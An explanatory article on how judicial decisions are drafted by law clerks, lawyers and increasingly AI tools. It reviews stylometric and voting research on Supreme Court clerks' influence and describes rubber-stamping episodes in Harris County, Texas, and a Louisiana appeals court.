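# Delegated drafting in judicial decisions, from law clerks to AI

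## How is a judicial decision written, and who takes part?

A judicial decision is a court's ruling on a dispute, usually with a written explanation of how the judge reached it. The judge signs it, but in many courts other people have written much of the text. Law clerks are lawyers, usually recent graduates, who work for a judge, and in the United States they have long drafted opinions. Lawyers for the winning side write some orders. More recently, some judges have turned to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to a prompt. Delegated drafting is any arrangement in which someone or something other than the deciding judge writes all or part of what the judge signs.

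A party who loses may appeal, asking a higher court to review the ruling for mistakes. A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Some precedents bind a court, usually because a higher court in the same system decided them, and others are only persuasive. A citation identifies a precedent by the parties' names, volume, page, court and year so that readers can look it up. An invented citation refers to a case, quotation or record that does not exist. Generative AI can produce convincing invented citations, and some have appeared in courts' own rulings. According to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after discovering that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law.

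### One ruling, from filing to docket

Suppose a warehouse supervisor sues her employer in a US federal trial court for unpaid overtime. The company files a motion for summary judgment, a request that the judge rule without a trial because no important fact is genuinely in dispute. Its lawyers argue that the overtime law does not cover her because she was a manager. Each side files a brief, a written argument with citations, and attaches exhibits such as sworn statements and time sheets. A docket clerk records every filing on the docket, the official list of what has happened in the case. Docket clerks work for the clerk of court, who manages the court's records and administration and has a very different job from a law clerk.

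The papers then go to chambers, meaning the judge's office and its staff. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, says in its *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) that no statute defines a law clerk's duties and that no two judges use their clerks in exactly the same way. In most chambers, though, clerks concentrate on research and writing, and a clerk usually starts the work on a motion like this one.

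Much of that early work is checking the briefs. Lawyers almost always present the facts incompletely or with a slant, so the clerk compares the two versions and checks both against the exhibits. The clerk reads the cited cases in full and uses a commercial database to see whether they are still good law. The clerk then does independent research in case both sides missed a controlling precedent. A judge can do all this alone or with software. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

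The clerk usually reports the results in a memorandum. A bench memo prepares the judge for oral argument and is often only a page or two long. It covers how the case arose, the facts, the issues, each side's arguments, and the points on which the judge may want to press the lawyers. A memo on a motion commonly also includes a recommended result with reasons. Some judges ask for recommendations, some do not want their clerks' views at all, and others discourage conclusions until after the argument. Interns, who are still law students, may also write bench memos. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), a writing guide for interns and clerks, advises them to verify the parties' positions and to look for authority that neither side cited.

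Some memos come from outside chambers. Each federal court of appeals has an office of staff attorneys, who work for the court as a whole. They handle many of the appeals that people bring without a lawyer, analysing the issues and recommending an outcome to the judges. Trial courts with many prisoner cases may also employ pro se law clerks ("pro se" means without a lawyer), who screen the complaints and prepare orders, including dismissals. A clerk may recommend dismissing a complaint and draft the order before any judge has studied the case.

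An AI tool can also write the memo. *AI in Chambers* (2025), a guide for judges by the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel, sets out a ten-phase routine. In the first phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review, all without AI. The tool then produces a neutral bench memo, under instructions to reach no conclusions, so the judge has formed a view of the case before an AI summary can influence it. In *the tool followed my instructions*, Schlegel reports that one such memo looked very much like the work of a serious research attorney. His law clerk then came to his office to offer a view of the case in person.

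Next, somebody writes the ruling, which may be a full opinion, a short order, or a single word, "Granted" or "Denied". The judge may also dictate reasons into the record. For an opinion, the Federal Judicial Center sets out five steps. The clerk first learns both sides' arguments and discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge, then does further research, plans which issues the court must decide, outlines the opinion, and writes it. In practice, there can be little difference between a memo and a draft. Some judges like a full memo on a case to take the form of an opinion, and some want the memo to come with a draft order that follows the clerk's recommendation.

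Judges differ widely in how much of the drafting they leave to clerks. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote his opinions in longhand and gave his clerks mostly nonlegal chores. Chief Justice William Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases, and that some drafts changed little before publication. Both examples come from *Legal scholarship highlight*, Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon's SCOTUSblog summary of their research on ghostwriting at the US Supreme Court. Most appellate judges now regard doing all their own research and writing as a thing of the past, according to scholarship cited in *Judgment and Inexperience* (Molloy, 2019).

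A party's lawyer may also write the draft. If the judge announces in court that the company has lost its motion, the judge may ask the supervisor's lawyer to write a proposed order, which is a draft ruling for the judge to sign. After a trial without a jury, some judges ask one side or both for proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law, which are numbered statements of what the evidence proved and which legal rules apply. Because the drafter has a client who wants to win, a law clerk reviews a proposed order in detail, checks that it matches the judge's ruling, and looks for the losing lawyer's signature as confirmation.

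In 2026, two of California's largest courts were testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). One of them, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, planned to use it mainly on civil motions, including those for summary judgment, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Federal judges have tried generative AI on smaller pieces of text, such as jury instructions and procedural histories, and *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) surveys how widely they use it.

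The judge then edits the draft, lightly or heavily. A clerk who disagrees with the result may say so when the judge asks, but must carry out the judge's instructions faithfully. In an appeals court, the other judges on the panel also read the draft, suggest changes, and sometimes write their own opinions.

Before a ruling is issued, chambers staff check it against the original sources. The Federal Judicial Center recommends that a law clerk other than the drafter check the citations, because a fresh reader catches more errors. The checker confirms the names, volume, court, page and year, and that each case supports the point it is cited for. If a real case does not say what the draft claims, the citation is unsupported, and the checker can find this only by reading the case. Staff check factual statements against the transcripts and exhibits, not just the briefs. For the final proofreading,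 one person reads the text aloud, including the punctuation, while another follows on the master copy. When the judge writes the draft, a clerk checks it. The Center designed this routine before ChatGPT existed, to catch human errors, but anyone who followed it would also discover an invented citation, because they would be unable to find the case.

Finally the judge signs, and the judicial assistant sends the original to the docket clerk, who files it in the official record. Copies go to the lawyers. A trial judge decides whether to publish the opinion; appeals courts post theirs on their websites, where legal publishers pick them up. Staff first remove metadata, the revisions and comments that word processors store in a document, and clerks owe their judges confidentiality about their work on a case. The public therefore sees one name and cannot tell who wrote which part. The use of AI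 may also go unseen. California's rules require judges to consider disclosing it, but as of March 2026 no rule made disclosure mandatory, KFI AM 640 reported. Sometimes only a mistake reveals the drafter, as when Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed errors in one of his docket entries on a law student, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

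### Courts with little staff

Many judges have nothing like a federal judge's chambers staff. *The Hidden Backbone of Justice*, a 2024 study of Texas court staffing by the Public Policy Research Institute, drew on 403 survey responses and 36 interviews. Urban judges described the benefit of staff attorneys for complex legal work, while judges in surrounding areas thought that even a shared one would help. In some counties the office of the clerk of court prepares judgments for the judge. The clerks who reported this did not think it was really their job, but county officials had interpreted the statutes as assigning it to them. A larger staff can still be too small for a busy urban court, and 55% of urban court staff said they had too few people for the work, compared with 29% of rural court staff.

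Even so, half of the court professionals in a 2026 survey reported rising caseloads, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, and shortages were worst among clerks and their staff. A judge without a law clerk may research alone, rely on the briefs, rule aloud with a sentence of explanation, or ask the winning lawyer to write the order. There is then no clerk to check the citations. Explanations may also be shorter, since trial judges in Maine say that their workload often prevents them from explaining rulings in more detail, Maine Public (2023) reported. An AI drafting tool would understandably appeal to judges in this position, but they would also be more likely to miss its mistakes.

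### What written reasons are for

A judge may decide a motion with one word, but a trial judge's reasons serve three functions, which the Supreme Court of Canada named in *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008). Reasons tell the parties why the case came out as it did, make the judge answerable to the public, and let an appeal court review the decision for mistakes. The supervisor who loses her overtime claim needs them to understand why she lost and to judge whether an appeal is worth the money.

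The Canadian case shows how much explanation these purposes require. A trial judge had convicted a man on three counts of sexual offences against his stepdaughter. The provincial appeals court set aside two of the convictions because it found the reasons deficient. Among other things, the judge had not explained why he rejected the man's plausible denial. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the convictions. It held that a judge need not discuss every piece of evidence, so long as the reasons show that the judge grappled with the live issues and that the evidence is logically connected to the verdict. The central issue in this trial was whom to believe, and the judge had explained why he believed the stepdaughter.

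Judges do not have to give full reasons in every case. In *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that parties appeal the judgment, not the reasons, and that judges have no general duty to give reasons in the abstract. But an appeal court may reverse a judgment if the reasons are missing or empty and this defeats the purpose of giving them. US federal rules are stricter for civil cases tried without a jury, where the judge must state findings of fact and conclusions of law, aloud or in writing.

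Delegated drafting makes the Canadian test less reliable. Appeal judges have to look in the written decision for signs that the trial judge grappled with the issues. If a clerk, a winning lawyer or an AI system wrote the decision, the text alone can't show whether the judge did that thinking, because the drafter could have supplied the signs.

The reasons given in a decision also guide later cases. Rosenthal and Yoon argue that an opinion, especially one from the Supreme Court, matters more for its reasoning than for who won. Michael Dorf, a law professor who once clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy, told *USA Today* that lower courts sometimes base a decision on their interpretation of a phrase that a clerk wrote (cited in the A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield*, 2022).

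### Finding the law, wording the reasons, deciding the result

A judge can delegate three tasks: finding the law, wording the reasons and deciding the result. Finding the law means locating and reading the statutes and precedents that govern the case. In the overtime suit, this includes searching for decisions about supervisors who spend most of a shift packing boxes. Wording the reasons means writing the text and choosing how to describe her duties, which precedent to put first and how broadly to state the rule. Deciding the result means choosing whether the company wins its motion.

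The conventional American view is that a judge may delegate the research and much of the wording but never the result. The Federal Judicial Center tells clerks that decision making "remains exclusively your judge's responsibility," though judges vary widely in how much they write themselves. In the words of a former Supreme Court clerk, "the judge does the deciding" even when the clerk does the writing. Schlegel applies the same limit to AI, which judges may use as long as they do not outsource their judgment. Rehnquist went further, writing that a justice must keep control of the explanation of the outcome as well as the outcome. Since his own clerks wrote most of the first drafts, he evidently thought that a judge could control an explanation without drafting it.

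Richard Posner (2013), after thirty years as a federal appeals judge, wrote that opinion writing obviously cannot be divorced from decision making. The overtime case shows why separating them might worry a judge. Suppose the judge leans toward the company. While writing the explanation, the judge may find that the time sheets don't support classifying the supervisor as a manager. A judge who edits someone else's draft learns of this problem only if the drafter reports it or leaves the gap visible, and fluent writing can hide the gap. Research can also tilt the result, because a judge who never hears of the controlling precedent cannot follow it. For this reason, the Center warns clerks not to skew their research toward the outcome they favour. When a memo arrives with a recommended result and an order ready to sign, a busy judge only has to agree.

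The distinction is still useful because some errors are harder to notice than others. Anyone with a law library can check whether a cited case exists and says what the judge claimed. A careless phrase may do no harm until another court relies on it years later. If the judge merely agreed with somebody else's decision, the published ruling may look the same as if the judge had decided the case.

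## How much do law clerks shape what judges write and decide?

Signed opinions do not name their drafters, so most statistical research on law clerks uses computers to search a judge's collected opinions for writing habits that suggest more than one writer. A smaller group of studies examines whether clerks also change how judges vote. Nearly all of this research concerns the US Supreme Court, where opinions are public and most justices have four clerks, who usually stay for one year.

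### Counting small words

Identifying an author from vocabulary is difficult because word choice also depends on the subject. Opinions about patents are full of patent words no matter who wrote them. Function words, such as "the", "of", "not" and "which", largely avoid this problem because they hold sentences together and have little to do with the topic. A writer should use "with" about as often in a tax case as in a murder case. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted function words in the unsigned *Federalist Papers*, essays in defence of the US Constitution, and concluded that James Madison was more likely to be the author than Alexander Hamilton.

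Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, used the same kind of evidence to test whether one person had written all the opinions a justice signed. When a justice hands the drafting to four clerks, the opinions reflect the clerks' writing habits as well as the justice's own, and the mixture keeps changing because most clerks leave after a year. The more a justice delegates, the more the rates of "the" and "of" should vary, both between opinions and between years.

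Their measure, the V score, uses 63 function words. For each of a justice's opinions, they worked out how many times each word would appear if the justice always used it at the same rate. This expected count is the length of the opinion multiplied by the word's share of everything the justice wrote. They then squared the gap between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count, and added up the results for all the words and opinions, treating the remaining vocabulary as one extra category. Statisticians call this total chi-squared. Because it grows with the number of opinions, K, they scaled it:

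V = [sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected] ÷ [63 × (K − 1)]

A justice whose word counts varied only by chance would score about 1. Documents that Rosenthal and Yoon filled with randomly chosen words by computer scored 1.005 on average.

As a made-up example, suppose two judges have each signed three 1,000-word opinions, and we count only "the" and "of".

| Invented counts | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Average |
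|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, "the" | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Judge A, "of" | 45 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Judge B, "the" | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Judge B, "of" | 52 | 40 | 28 | 40 |

The opinions are equally long, so the expected counts are the averages. For Judge A, "the" contributes (10² + 0² + 10²) ÷ 70, or 2.86, and "of" contributes (5² + 2² + 3²) ÷ 40, or 0.95. All the other words add 0.09, for a total of 3.90. With two function words and three opinions, the divisor is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, so Judge A scores 0.97, about what chance would produce. The same steps give Judge B a score of 4.69. The two judges have identical averages and differ only in spread. Judge B may have had a different clerk draft each opinion, or may just write inconsistently.

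### What the Supreme Court's opinions show

Rosenthal and Yoon downloaded the Court's published opinions from 1791 onward and scored the signed majority opinions of at least 250 words. Every justice scored well above 1. As a check, they scored Posner and another federal appeals judge, Frank Easterbrook, both known for writing their own opinions.

| Judge | V score | What people have said about the drafting |
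|---|---|---|
| Holmes | 1.78 | Wrote in longhand, gave clerks minor chores |
| Easterbrook | 2.42 | Writes his own, apart from one draft by each clerk |
| Douglas | 2.53 | Said he wrote all his own opinions |
| Posner | 2.60 | Writes his own drafts, clerks criticise them |
| Rehnquist | 3.01 | Clerks wrote nearly all the first drafts |
| Scalia | 3.08 | Reputed to draft his own |
| Marshall | 3.33 | Reputed to rely heavily on clerks |
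| Blackmun | 3.70 | Gave clerks unusual control, according to one historian |
| O'Connor | 3.85 | Little written about her clerks' role |

The justices at the extremes fit the hypothesis well. Holmes has the lowest score in the Court's history, and his scores barely moved from year to year, while O'Connor's moved more than those of any other justice the researchers plotted. The average score also rose over time, from 2.59 under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s to 2.92 under Warren in the 1950s and 1960s and 3.56 under Rehnquist. Historians describe a similar change in the clerks' job. Clerks began as stenographers, became assistants around 1920, and from the 1950s worked more like associates in a law firm.

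Rehnquist's clerks wrote his first drafts, yet he scored slightly lower than Scalia, who reputedly wrote his own. Rosenthal and Yoon call their evidence circumstantial and note that the score might mislead, since a justice may edit clerks' drafts closely, clerks may imitate the justice's style well, and some people write unevenly without any help.

Longer opinions can also raise the V score when the style is no more varied. If each of Judge B's three invented opinions were twice as long, with "the" and "of" in the same proportions, the score would double to about 9.4. Length has no effect on the score only when a writer's style varies purely by chance, and no justice's does. Opinions averaged 1,851 words under Taft and 4,384 under Rehnquist, so some of the rise in the scores probably comes from length alone. The comparison with Posner and Easterbrook has the same weakness, because their opinions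 are much shorter than O'Connor's. A crude correction is to subtract the 1 that chance produces and divide the remainder by the average length in thousands of words. This gives O'Connor 0.58 and Posner and Easterbrook 0.59 each. Rosenthal and Yoon were puzzled to find lower scores in the dissents of Stevens, Kennedy and Scalia than in the three justices' majority opinions. Length could explain this too, because dissents are usually shorter.

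Their evidence that justices have recognisable styles is stronger. For each pair of justices, they trained a program on all but one of the pair's majority opinions and used it to predict who signed the one left out. For the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, the program was right at least 70% of the time in 68 of 72 comparisons. It correctly identified Breyer's opinions against Ginsburg's 94% of the time, but Thomas's against O'Connor's less than half the time. Clerks were drafting in most of these chambers, so the program may have been recognising the style of a chambers as much as that of one person.

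*A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2016) looks for clerks' influence through staff turnover. A justice who writes alone should have a more consistent style from year to year than one whose clerks change every summer. Using 25,407 decisions from 1792 to 2008, the paper calculates the relative frequency of 307 function words in each justice's opinions for each year and compares it with the justice's writing in all other years.

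Among the 65 justices the researchers could study after 1885, those with more clerks wrote in a less consistent style. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for a general trend over time and for how much each justice had written, since a larger body of text gives a steadier profile. Up to about 1940, adding a clerk went with a less consistent style, but the relationship faded afterwards. Rosenthal and Yoon also found that style became less consistent, but they found a steady change only after 1950.

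Over the same period, the Court's opinions grew more alike. Carlson and colleagues measured how much each opinion differed from the others issued that year, and the differences shrank over time. Without specifying a date in advance, they estimated when the trend changed, and the best estimate was 1926, soon after clerks began doing substantive work. Their explanation is that clerks write alike. Most come from the same few law schools at about the same age, so a justice's opinions change with each new group of clerks while the nine chambers come to sound more similar.

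This is plausible but uncertain, for two reasons. A longer text gives a less noisy profile, so longer opinions would tend to look more alike even if nobody's style had changed. Clerks also took on more work gradually, during a century in which much else about legal writing changed, and Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of clerks from other causes that changed over the same period.

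### When the drafter is known

All of this research relies on guesses about who wrote what. Easterbrook gave researchers a rare chance to check. He writes his own opinions but lets each clerk prepare the first draft of one, typically towards the end of the clerkship. In *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012), Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon tried to find those drafts among about 1,630 opinions published under his name between 1984 and 2010. He did not tell them, in confidence, which ones his clerks had drafted until they had ranked the opinions.

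They combined four measures of style: function words, punctuation, the pattern of the 100 most common words, and the number of words that Easterbrook rarely used. For the last measure, they counted only words that appeared in more than five opinions, so that an opinion about a racehorse would not look suspicious just because it used the word "foal". To tune the method, they added one opinion by another judge of the same court to each year's batch and adjusted the weights until those opinions stood out.

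The method worked well on a fresh set of planted opinions written by other judges. When opinions were ranked from most to least suspicious, the planted ones averaged the 26th percentile and came first in eight of the 26 years. The clerks' drafts averaged only the 45th percentile, where guessing would give the 50th. That result just passes a lenient statistical test, which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten. Retraining the method on half of the known clerk drafts and testing it on the other half improved the average to the 40th percentile, but that gain was still too small to distinguish from luck.

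A clerk who has spent months reading a judge's prose can therefore draft an opinion that, after heavy editing by the judge, is very hard to tell from the judge's own writing. This could explain Rehnquist's modest score. It also means that a consistent style doesn't show that the judge did the writing. Easterbrook's practice is unusual, though, and clerks' writing would presumably be easier to detect if a judge handed over most of the drafting from the first week and edited lightly.

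Other work supports this. Carlson and colleagues describe a 2002 study of 71 opinions from the Court's 1985 term, in which Paul Wahlbeck, James Spriggs and Lee Sigelman found individual clerks easier to recognise in Justice Marshall's opinions than in Justice Powell's. Powell's chambers passed drafts through several editors, which blurred each clerk's style. Carlson and colleagues also describe the main contrary result, an unpublished 2014 paper by Ian Sulam. He built style profiles of clerks from their memos about which cases the Court should hear, and profiles of the justices from their books, articles and earlier opinions. In nearly every case the opinions matched the justice better than the clerk. But clerks might have written the earlier opinions, so a match with the justice's profile could still be a match with the house style.

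### From wording to votes

A clerk could write an entire opinion without affecting who wins, because the justices normally vote at a private conference before anyone starts drafting. Occasionally, though, a draft changes the vote. When Posner clerked for Justice William Brennan, he apparently misunderstood his instructions in *Sanders v. United States* (1963) and wrote an opinion for the side that had lost at conference. Brennan and the other justices found it convincing and changed their minds.

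Rehnquist dismissed the idea that such influence was common. He wrote that the image of the clerk as "a legal Rasputin" could be discarded at once, since no eminent middle-aged lawyer would consciously give up his views because a "stripling clerk" told him to. But in 1957, soon after his own clerkship, he also warned in *U.S. News & World Report* that clerks, most of them on the political left, could influence the justices, especially over which cases the Court agreed to hear. The two positions are compatible, because a justice who would never take orders from a clerk may still read a summary that the clerk has unconsciously slanted.

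Clerks' influence on votes is difficult to test because justices choose their clerks. Conservative justices tend to hire conservatives, so a conservative vote in a chambers full of conservative clerks is very weak evidence that the clerks influenced it. Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, collected the party loyalties of 532 former clerks and found that these still predicted justices' votes after controlling for the justices' own preferences. They estimated that the effect was roughly one-third as large as that of the justice's own ideology. But a justice who is becoming more liberal may both hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes, so the clerks would seem to have caused a change that was already under way.

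*Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this problem by using the timing of hiring. Clerks often accept the job a year or so before they start, so those who arrive in summer 2015 reflect what the justice wanted in 2014. The paper compares the change in a justice's votes from one term to the next with the change in the clerks' politics, while allowing for each justice's own long-term drift. If the votes shift when new clerks arrive, the shift is unlikely to be a by-product of the hiring decision, because the justice made that decision earlier.

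In *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary*, the working paper that preceded the published article, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2017) measured the clerks' politics by their campaign donations, which American law requires candidates to disclose. A statistical scale places each donor between very liberal and very conservative according to whom the donor supported. About 5% of the general public have ever made a disclosed donation, but 72% of the 1,599 clerks had. The paper matched those clerks to 66,209 votes that the justices cast between 1960 and 2009.

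The overall effect was small. When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, a sizeable step on the donors' scale, the share of conservative votes rose by about one percentage point. Justices cast about 4% more conservative votes in the term with their most conservative clerks than in the term with their most liberal ones. Since they voted conservatively a little under half the time, that is roughly two extra conservative votes in every hundred.

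In the cases that people care about most, the same comparison gave much larger figures:

| Type of case | Increase in conservative votes, most liberal to most conservative clerks |
|---|---|
| All cases | 4% |
| Close cases | 12% |
| High-profile cases | 17% |
| Legally significant cases | 22% |

In the working paper, a case counted as close if the Court decided it 5–4 or 6–3, as high-profile if it reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and as legally significant if *Congressional Quarterly* listed it as major. The researchers found almost no clerk influence in cases outside these categories. The effect was largest in cases about civil rights and the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion.

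Bonica and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that clerks persuade their justices rather than simply decide cases for them. Justices who left decisions to clerks would presumably do so in dull cases, where the effect was close to zero, while clerks who argue for an outcome would try hardest in the famous ones. The inference is reasonable but indirect. When the law points clearly one way, a clerk has little room to change the vote, so the effect would be small whether clerks worked by persuasion or by selective research. The researchers also tested whether clerks had more influence over justices with high V scores, or over justices who had clerks write first drafts. Both estimates were in that direction, but neither was precise enough to rely on.

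One check supports the main estimate. The clerks of one to five years earlier or later had no detectable connection with a justice's votes, as we would expect if the clerks caused the change. The assumption about when clerks were hired is less secure. In the researchers' survey, 62 former clerks recalled getting the offer, on average, only ten months before they started, when the previous term was already in progress. Using only cases argued from January to June, after most hiring would have finished, gave similar results. Most clerks made their donations after the clerkship, and 28% never donated. The researchers think this missing information makes their estimate too low. One simulation implied a true effect of about two percentage points, twice the main figure. Yet when they predicted the clerks' politics from their law school, gender and previous judge, the estimate was about the same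 size but too uncertain to rule out zero.

Rehnquist was therefore close to right about ordinary cases, but least right about landmark cases, where a single vote can settle the law for decades. His worry about politics also had some basis, since *The Political Ideology of Law Clerks* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2017) found that clerks across the American courts are disproportionately liberal.

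Votes record only who won, so they miss a clerk's effect on the wording that lower courts rely on. Clerks also advise on which of the thousands of petitions the Court should accept, the stage that worried Rehnquist in 1957. The voting studies by Peppers and Zorn and by Bonica and colleagues cover only the cases the Court accepted.

### Below the Supreme Court

The evidence for other courts is thin. Carlson and colleagues recount the best-known attempt, a 2005 study of 98 federal appeals judges by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati. Choi and Gulati ran samples of each judge's opinions through file-compression software, on the theory that texts by one author share more patterns and so shrink more. The method failed to pick out Posner, Easterbrook and Michael Boudin, three judges reputed to write their own opinions. Simpler measures, such as how often judges cited their own past opinions, matched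 expectations better. But Rosenthal and Yoon point out that clerks can also cite a judge's past opinions.

None of these researchers measured clerks' influence in trial courts, and their methods would be hard to use there. The V score requires long signed opinions, but many trial rulings are a page or less. Carlson and colleagues rely on clerks leaving every year, but some courts employ permanent clerks, and a clerk who drafted everything for a decade would give the judge a consistent style. Bonica and colleagues need votes that can be labeled liberal or conservative, and a ruling on a late filing usually can't be labeled either way.

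Their finding that clerks hardly matter in minor cases may not carry over to lower courts either. The Supreme Court picks nearly all of its cases, so even the minor ones get the attention of nine justices. When a pro se law clerk drafts the dismissal of a prisoner's complaint, the judge may be relying on the clerk for the facts, the law and the recommended result. Delegated decisions seem more likely there than at the Supreme Court, but nobody in this literature has measured how often judges simply adopt the clerk's recommendation.

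These studies also did not check the opinions for mistakes. Rosenthal and Yoon leave open whether more delegation made the Court's work better or worse, and an opinion that misquoted the trial record would get the same V score as one that quoted it correctly.

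## What went wrong with delegated drafting before AI?

Court files, unlike measures of writing style, can sometimes show whether a judge read a ruling before signing it, because they keep the drafts, the dates and the uncorrected mistakes. Two episodes from before generative AI left unusually full records. In Harris County, Texas, trial judges signed prosecutors' proposed orders in death-penalty cases. In Louisiana, the judges of an appeals court let an employee decide prisoners' petitions in the judges' names.

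### Signing the prosecutors' draft in Harris County

In post-conviction review, also called state habeas corpus, a prisoner whose ordinary appeal has failed can ask a state court to consider facts that never came out at trial. A typical claim is that the defence lawyer failed to look for evidence that might have changed the verdict or the sentence. Under a 1995 Texas law, the trial judge in a death-penalty case decides the disputed facts and makes written findings after both sides have filed proposed versions. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision, but it gives the trial judge's findings almost total deference. Federal courts then defer to the state courts. Whoever writes the trial court's findings therefore largely settles the facts for every later judge.

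Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the findings that Harris County judges signed after 1995 with the drafts that prosecutors had sent them. Prosecutors opposed the prisoner's claims in 191 of the 199 sets of findings with complete records. In 183 of these (96%), the judge adopted all of the prosecutors' findings word for word. In 167 of the 183, the judge did not even change the heading, so the court's official findings were still titled as the State's proposed findings. In the other 16, the judge made only cosmetic changes, such as a new title. Of the 40 judges whose records were complete, 34 had never rejected a finding that prosecutors proposed. The researchers could confirm only three contested cases in which a judge adopted the prisoner's draft.

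Such figures do not prove neglect, since most post-conviction claims may be weak and a judge could study a draft and agree with all of it. But in many cases the dates make careful study hard to believe. Prosecutors filed 105 proposed findings in Bill Gates's case on 18 March 2008, and the judge signed them the next day. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed six days before prosecutors filed their draft. In another case, a judge signed the State's findings ten days before the prisoner submitted his own, although the case was not hers. She withdrew her signature, but the judge whose case it was had already signed an identical copy.

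Anthony Medina, a prisoner on death row, claimed that his trial lawyers, one of whom was named Millin, had prepared badly. The prosecutor's filings misspelled the name as "Mullin", and so did a sworn statement by the lead defence lawyer, who had worked with Millin before. Steiker and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor had prepared both the sworn statement and the findings that relied on it. The judge adopted all 254 findings without correcting the misspellings.

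The sworn statement also contained a more serious error. The lead lawyer said he had chosen not to collect records of Medina's good behaviour in jail because such evidence rarely impresses juries. But the trial transcript shows him telling the jury that Medina had behaved well in jail, until prosecutors objected that he had no evidence for it. A judge or clerk who checked the draft against the transcript would have found the contradiction. Marcus, one of the three researchers, represents Medina in federal court, which gives him a stake in the case, but anyone can compare the two documents.

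Sending a case back did not always produce a fresh decision. Steven Butler argued that he was intellectually disabled, which would have barred his execution. The State relied on a psychologist who later, after disciplinary proceedings, agreed to stop evaluating death-row prisoners. The Court of Criminal Appeals told the trial court to reconsider. Prosecutors then sent the judge a new draft whose main change was to delete the word "credible" from references to the psychologist's sworn statement. The judge signed it unchanged and never asked Butler's lawyers for a draft.

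At least one signed draft led to a result that federal courts later rejected. Martin Draughon said that he had fired over a crowd while fleeing a robbery and had not meant to hit anyone. After his conviction, he produced an expert who thought the fatal bullet had ricocheted, which fitted his account. The trial judge held no hearing and signed findings that dismissed the new evidence. A federal court held a hearing and ruled for Draughon, and the appeals court agreed. Steiker and colleagues do not estimate how many other findings were wrong, so the 96% is a rate of copying, not of error.

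The study offers several explanations for the copying. The judges had no law clerks, and Harris County sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003 alone, which later led to many long petitions. Judges were usually reviewing trials they had presided over. They also faced partisan elections, and at least 37 of the 47 who signed findings had once worked for the county's prosecutors. Above all, higher courts kept accepting the results. When one judge recommended relief on her last day in office, the Court of Criminal Appeals remarked on the date and rejected her findings, though it had accepted denials from other departing judges without complaint.

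Death-penalty cases from one county don't show how often judges copy in ordinary lawsuits, where the stakes and politics differ. But copying also happened outside that county. In Alabama, state courts adopted an 89-page order written by the attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, with the word "proposed" still in the title, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025).

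### An employee's rulings under judges' names in Louisiana

Unlike the Texas drafter, who wanted one side to win, the Louisiana drafter worked for the court. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed how Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal (not the federal Fifth Circuit) handled petitions from prisoners without lawyers. State law required three judges to review each petition. At a meeting in February 1994, Judge Edward Dufresne proposed that panels rule only on "special or unusual" petitions and that he oversee the rest. The minutes record the change in two sentences, between two items about office equipment.

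The work went to Jerrold Peterson, the court's staff director. He wrote 15 stock rulings, which his assistant pasted into the cases. They were typically one or two sentences long and vague enough to fit most claims. Three judges let the rulings go out under their names. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schexnayder, 2019), filed by one of the prisoners, describes the list as all denials, apart from an order that allowed a prisoner a copy of a court document. The court eventually charged the local parish $300 for each petition. ProPublica found records of at least 5,000 petitions handled this way and at least $1.7 million in fees.

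Prisoners had noticed that denials arrived within days, when other appeals courts in the state took months, and that the wording never varied. They could prove nothing until May 2007. After the judges told Peterson they were dismissing him over a different matter, he described the practice in letters to them, the state commission on judicial misconduct and a newspaper, and then killed himself. He wrote that a judge had signed his rulings "without so much as a glance" at the petitions. The court went back to panels of three judges but did not tell the prisoners whose petitions it had mishandled. Karla Baker, a former clerk at the court, eventually took copies of Peterson's documents to a client in the state prison at Angola, and prisoners across Louisiana began asking for a new review.

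In *State v. Cordero* (2008), the Louisiana Supreme Court sent the petitions back to the same appeals court. It adopted a plan that the appeals judges had proposed at a meeting that Dufresne chaired. Panels drawn at random from five judges would decide the cases, and by the court's account none of the five had played any part in the old system. Justice John Weimer thought that this would look improper and wanted judges from elsewhere. Justice Catherine Kimball replied that other appeals courts should not have to absorb the work, that retired judges would cost about $200,000, and that many of the prisoners had already had a full appeal.

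The new panels took three years to consider petitions from 454 prisoners. They found no error in the stock denials apart from a dozen procedural mistakes, according to The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (2019). No prisoner won relief, and no judge faced discipline.

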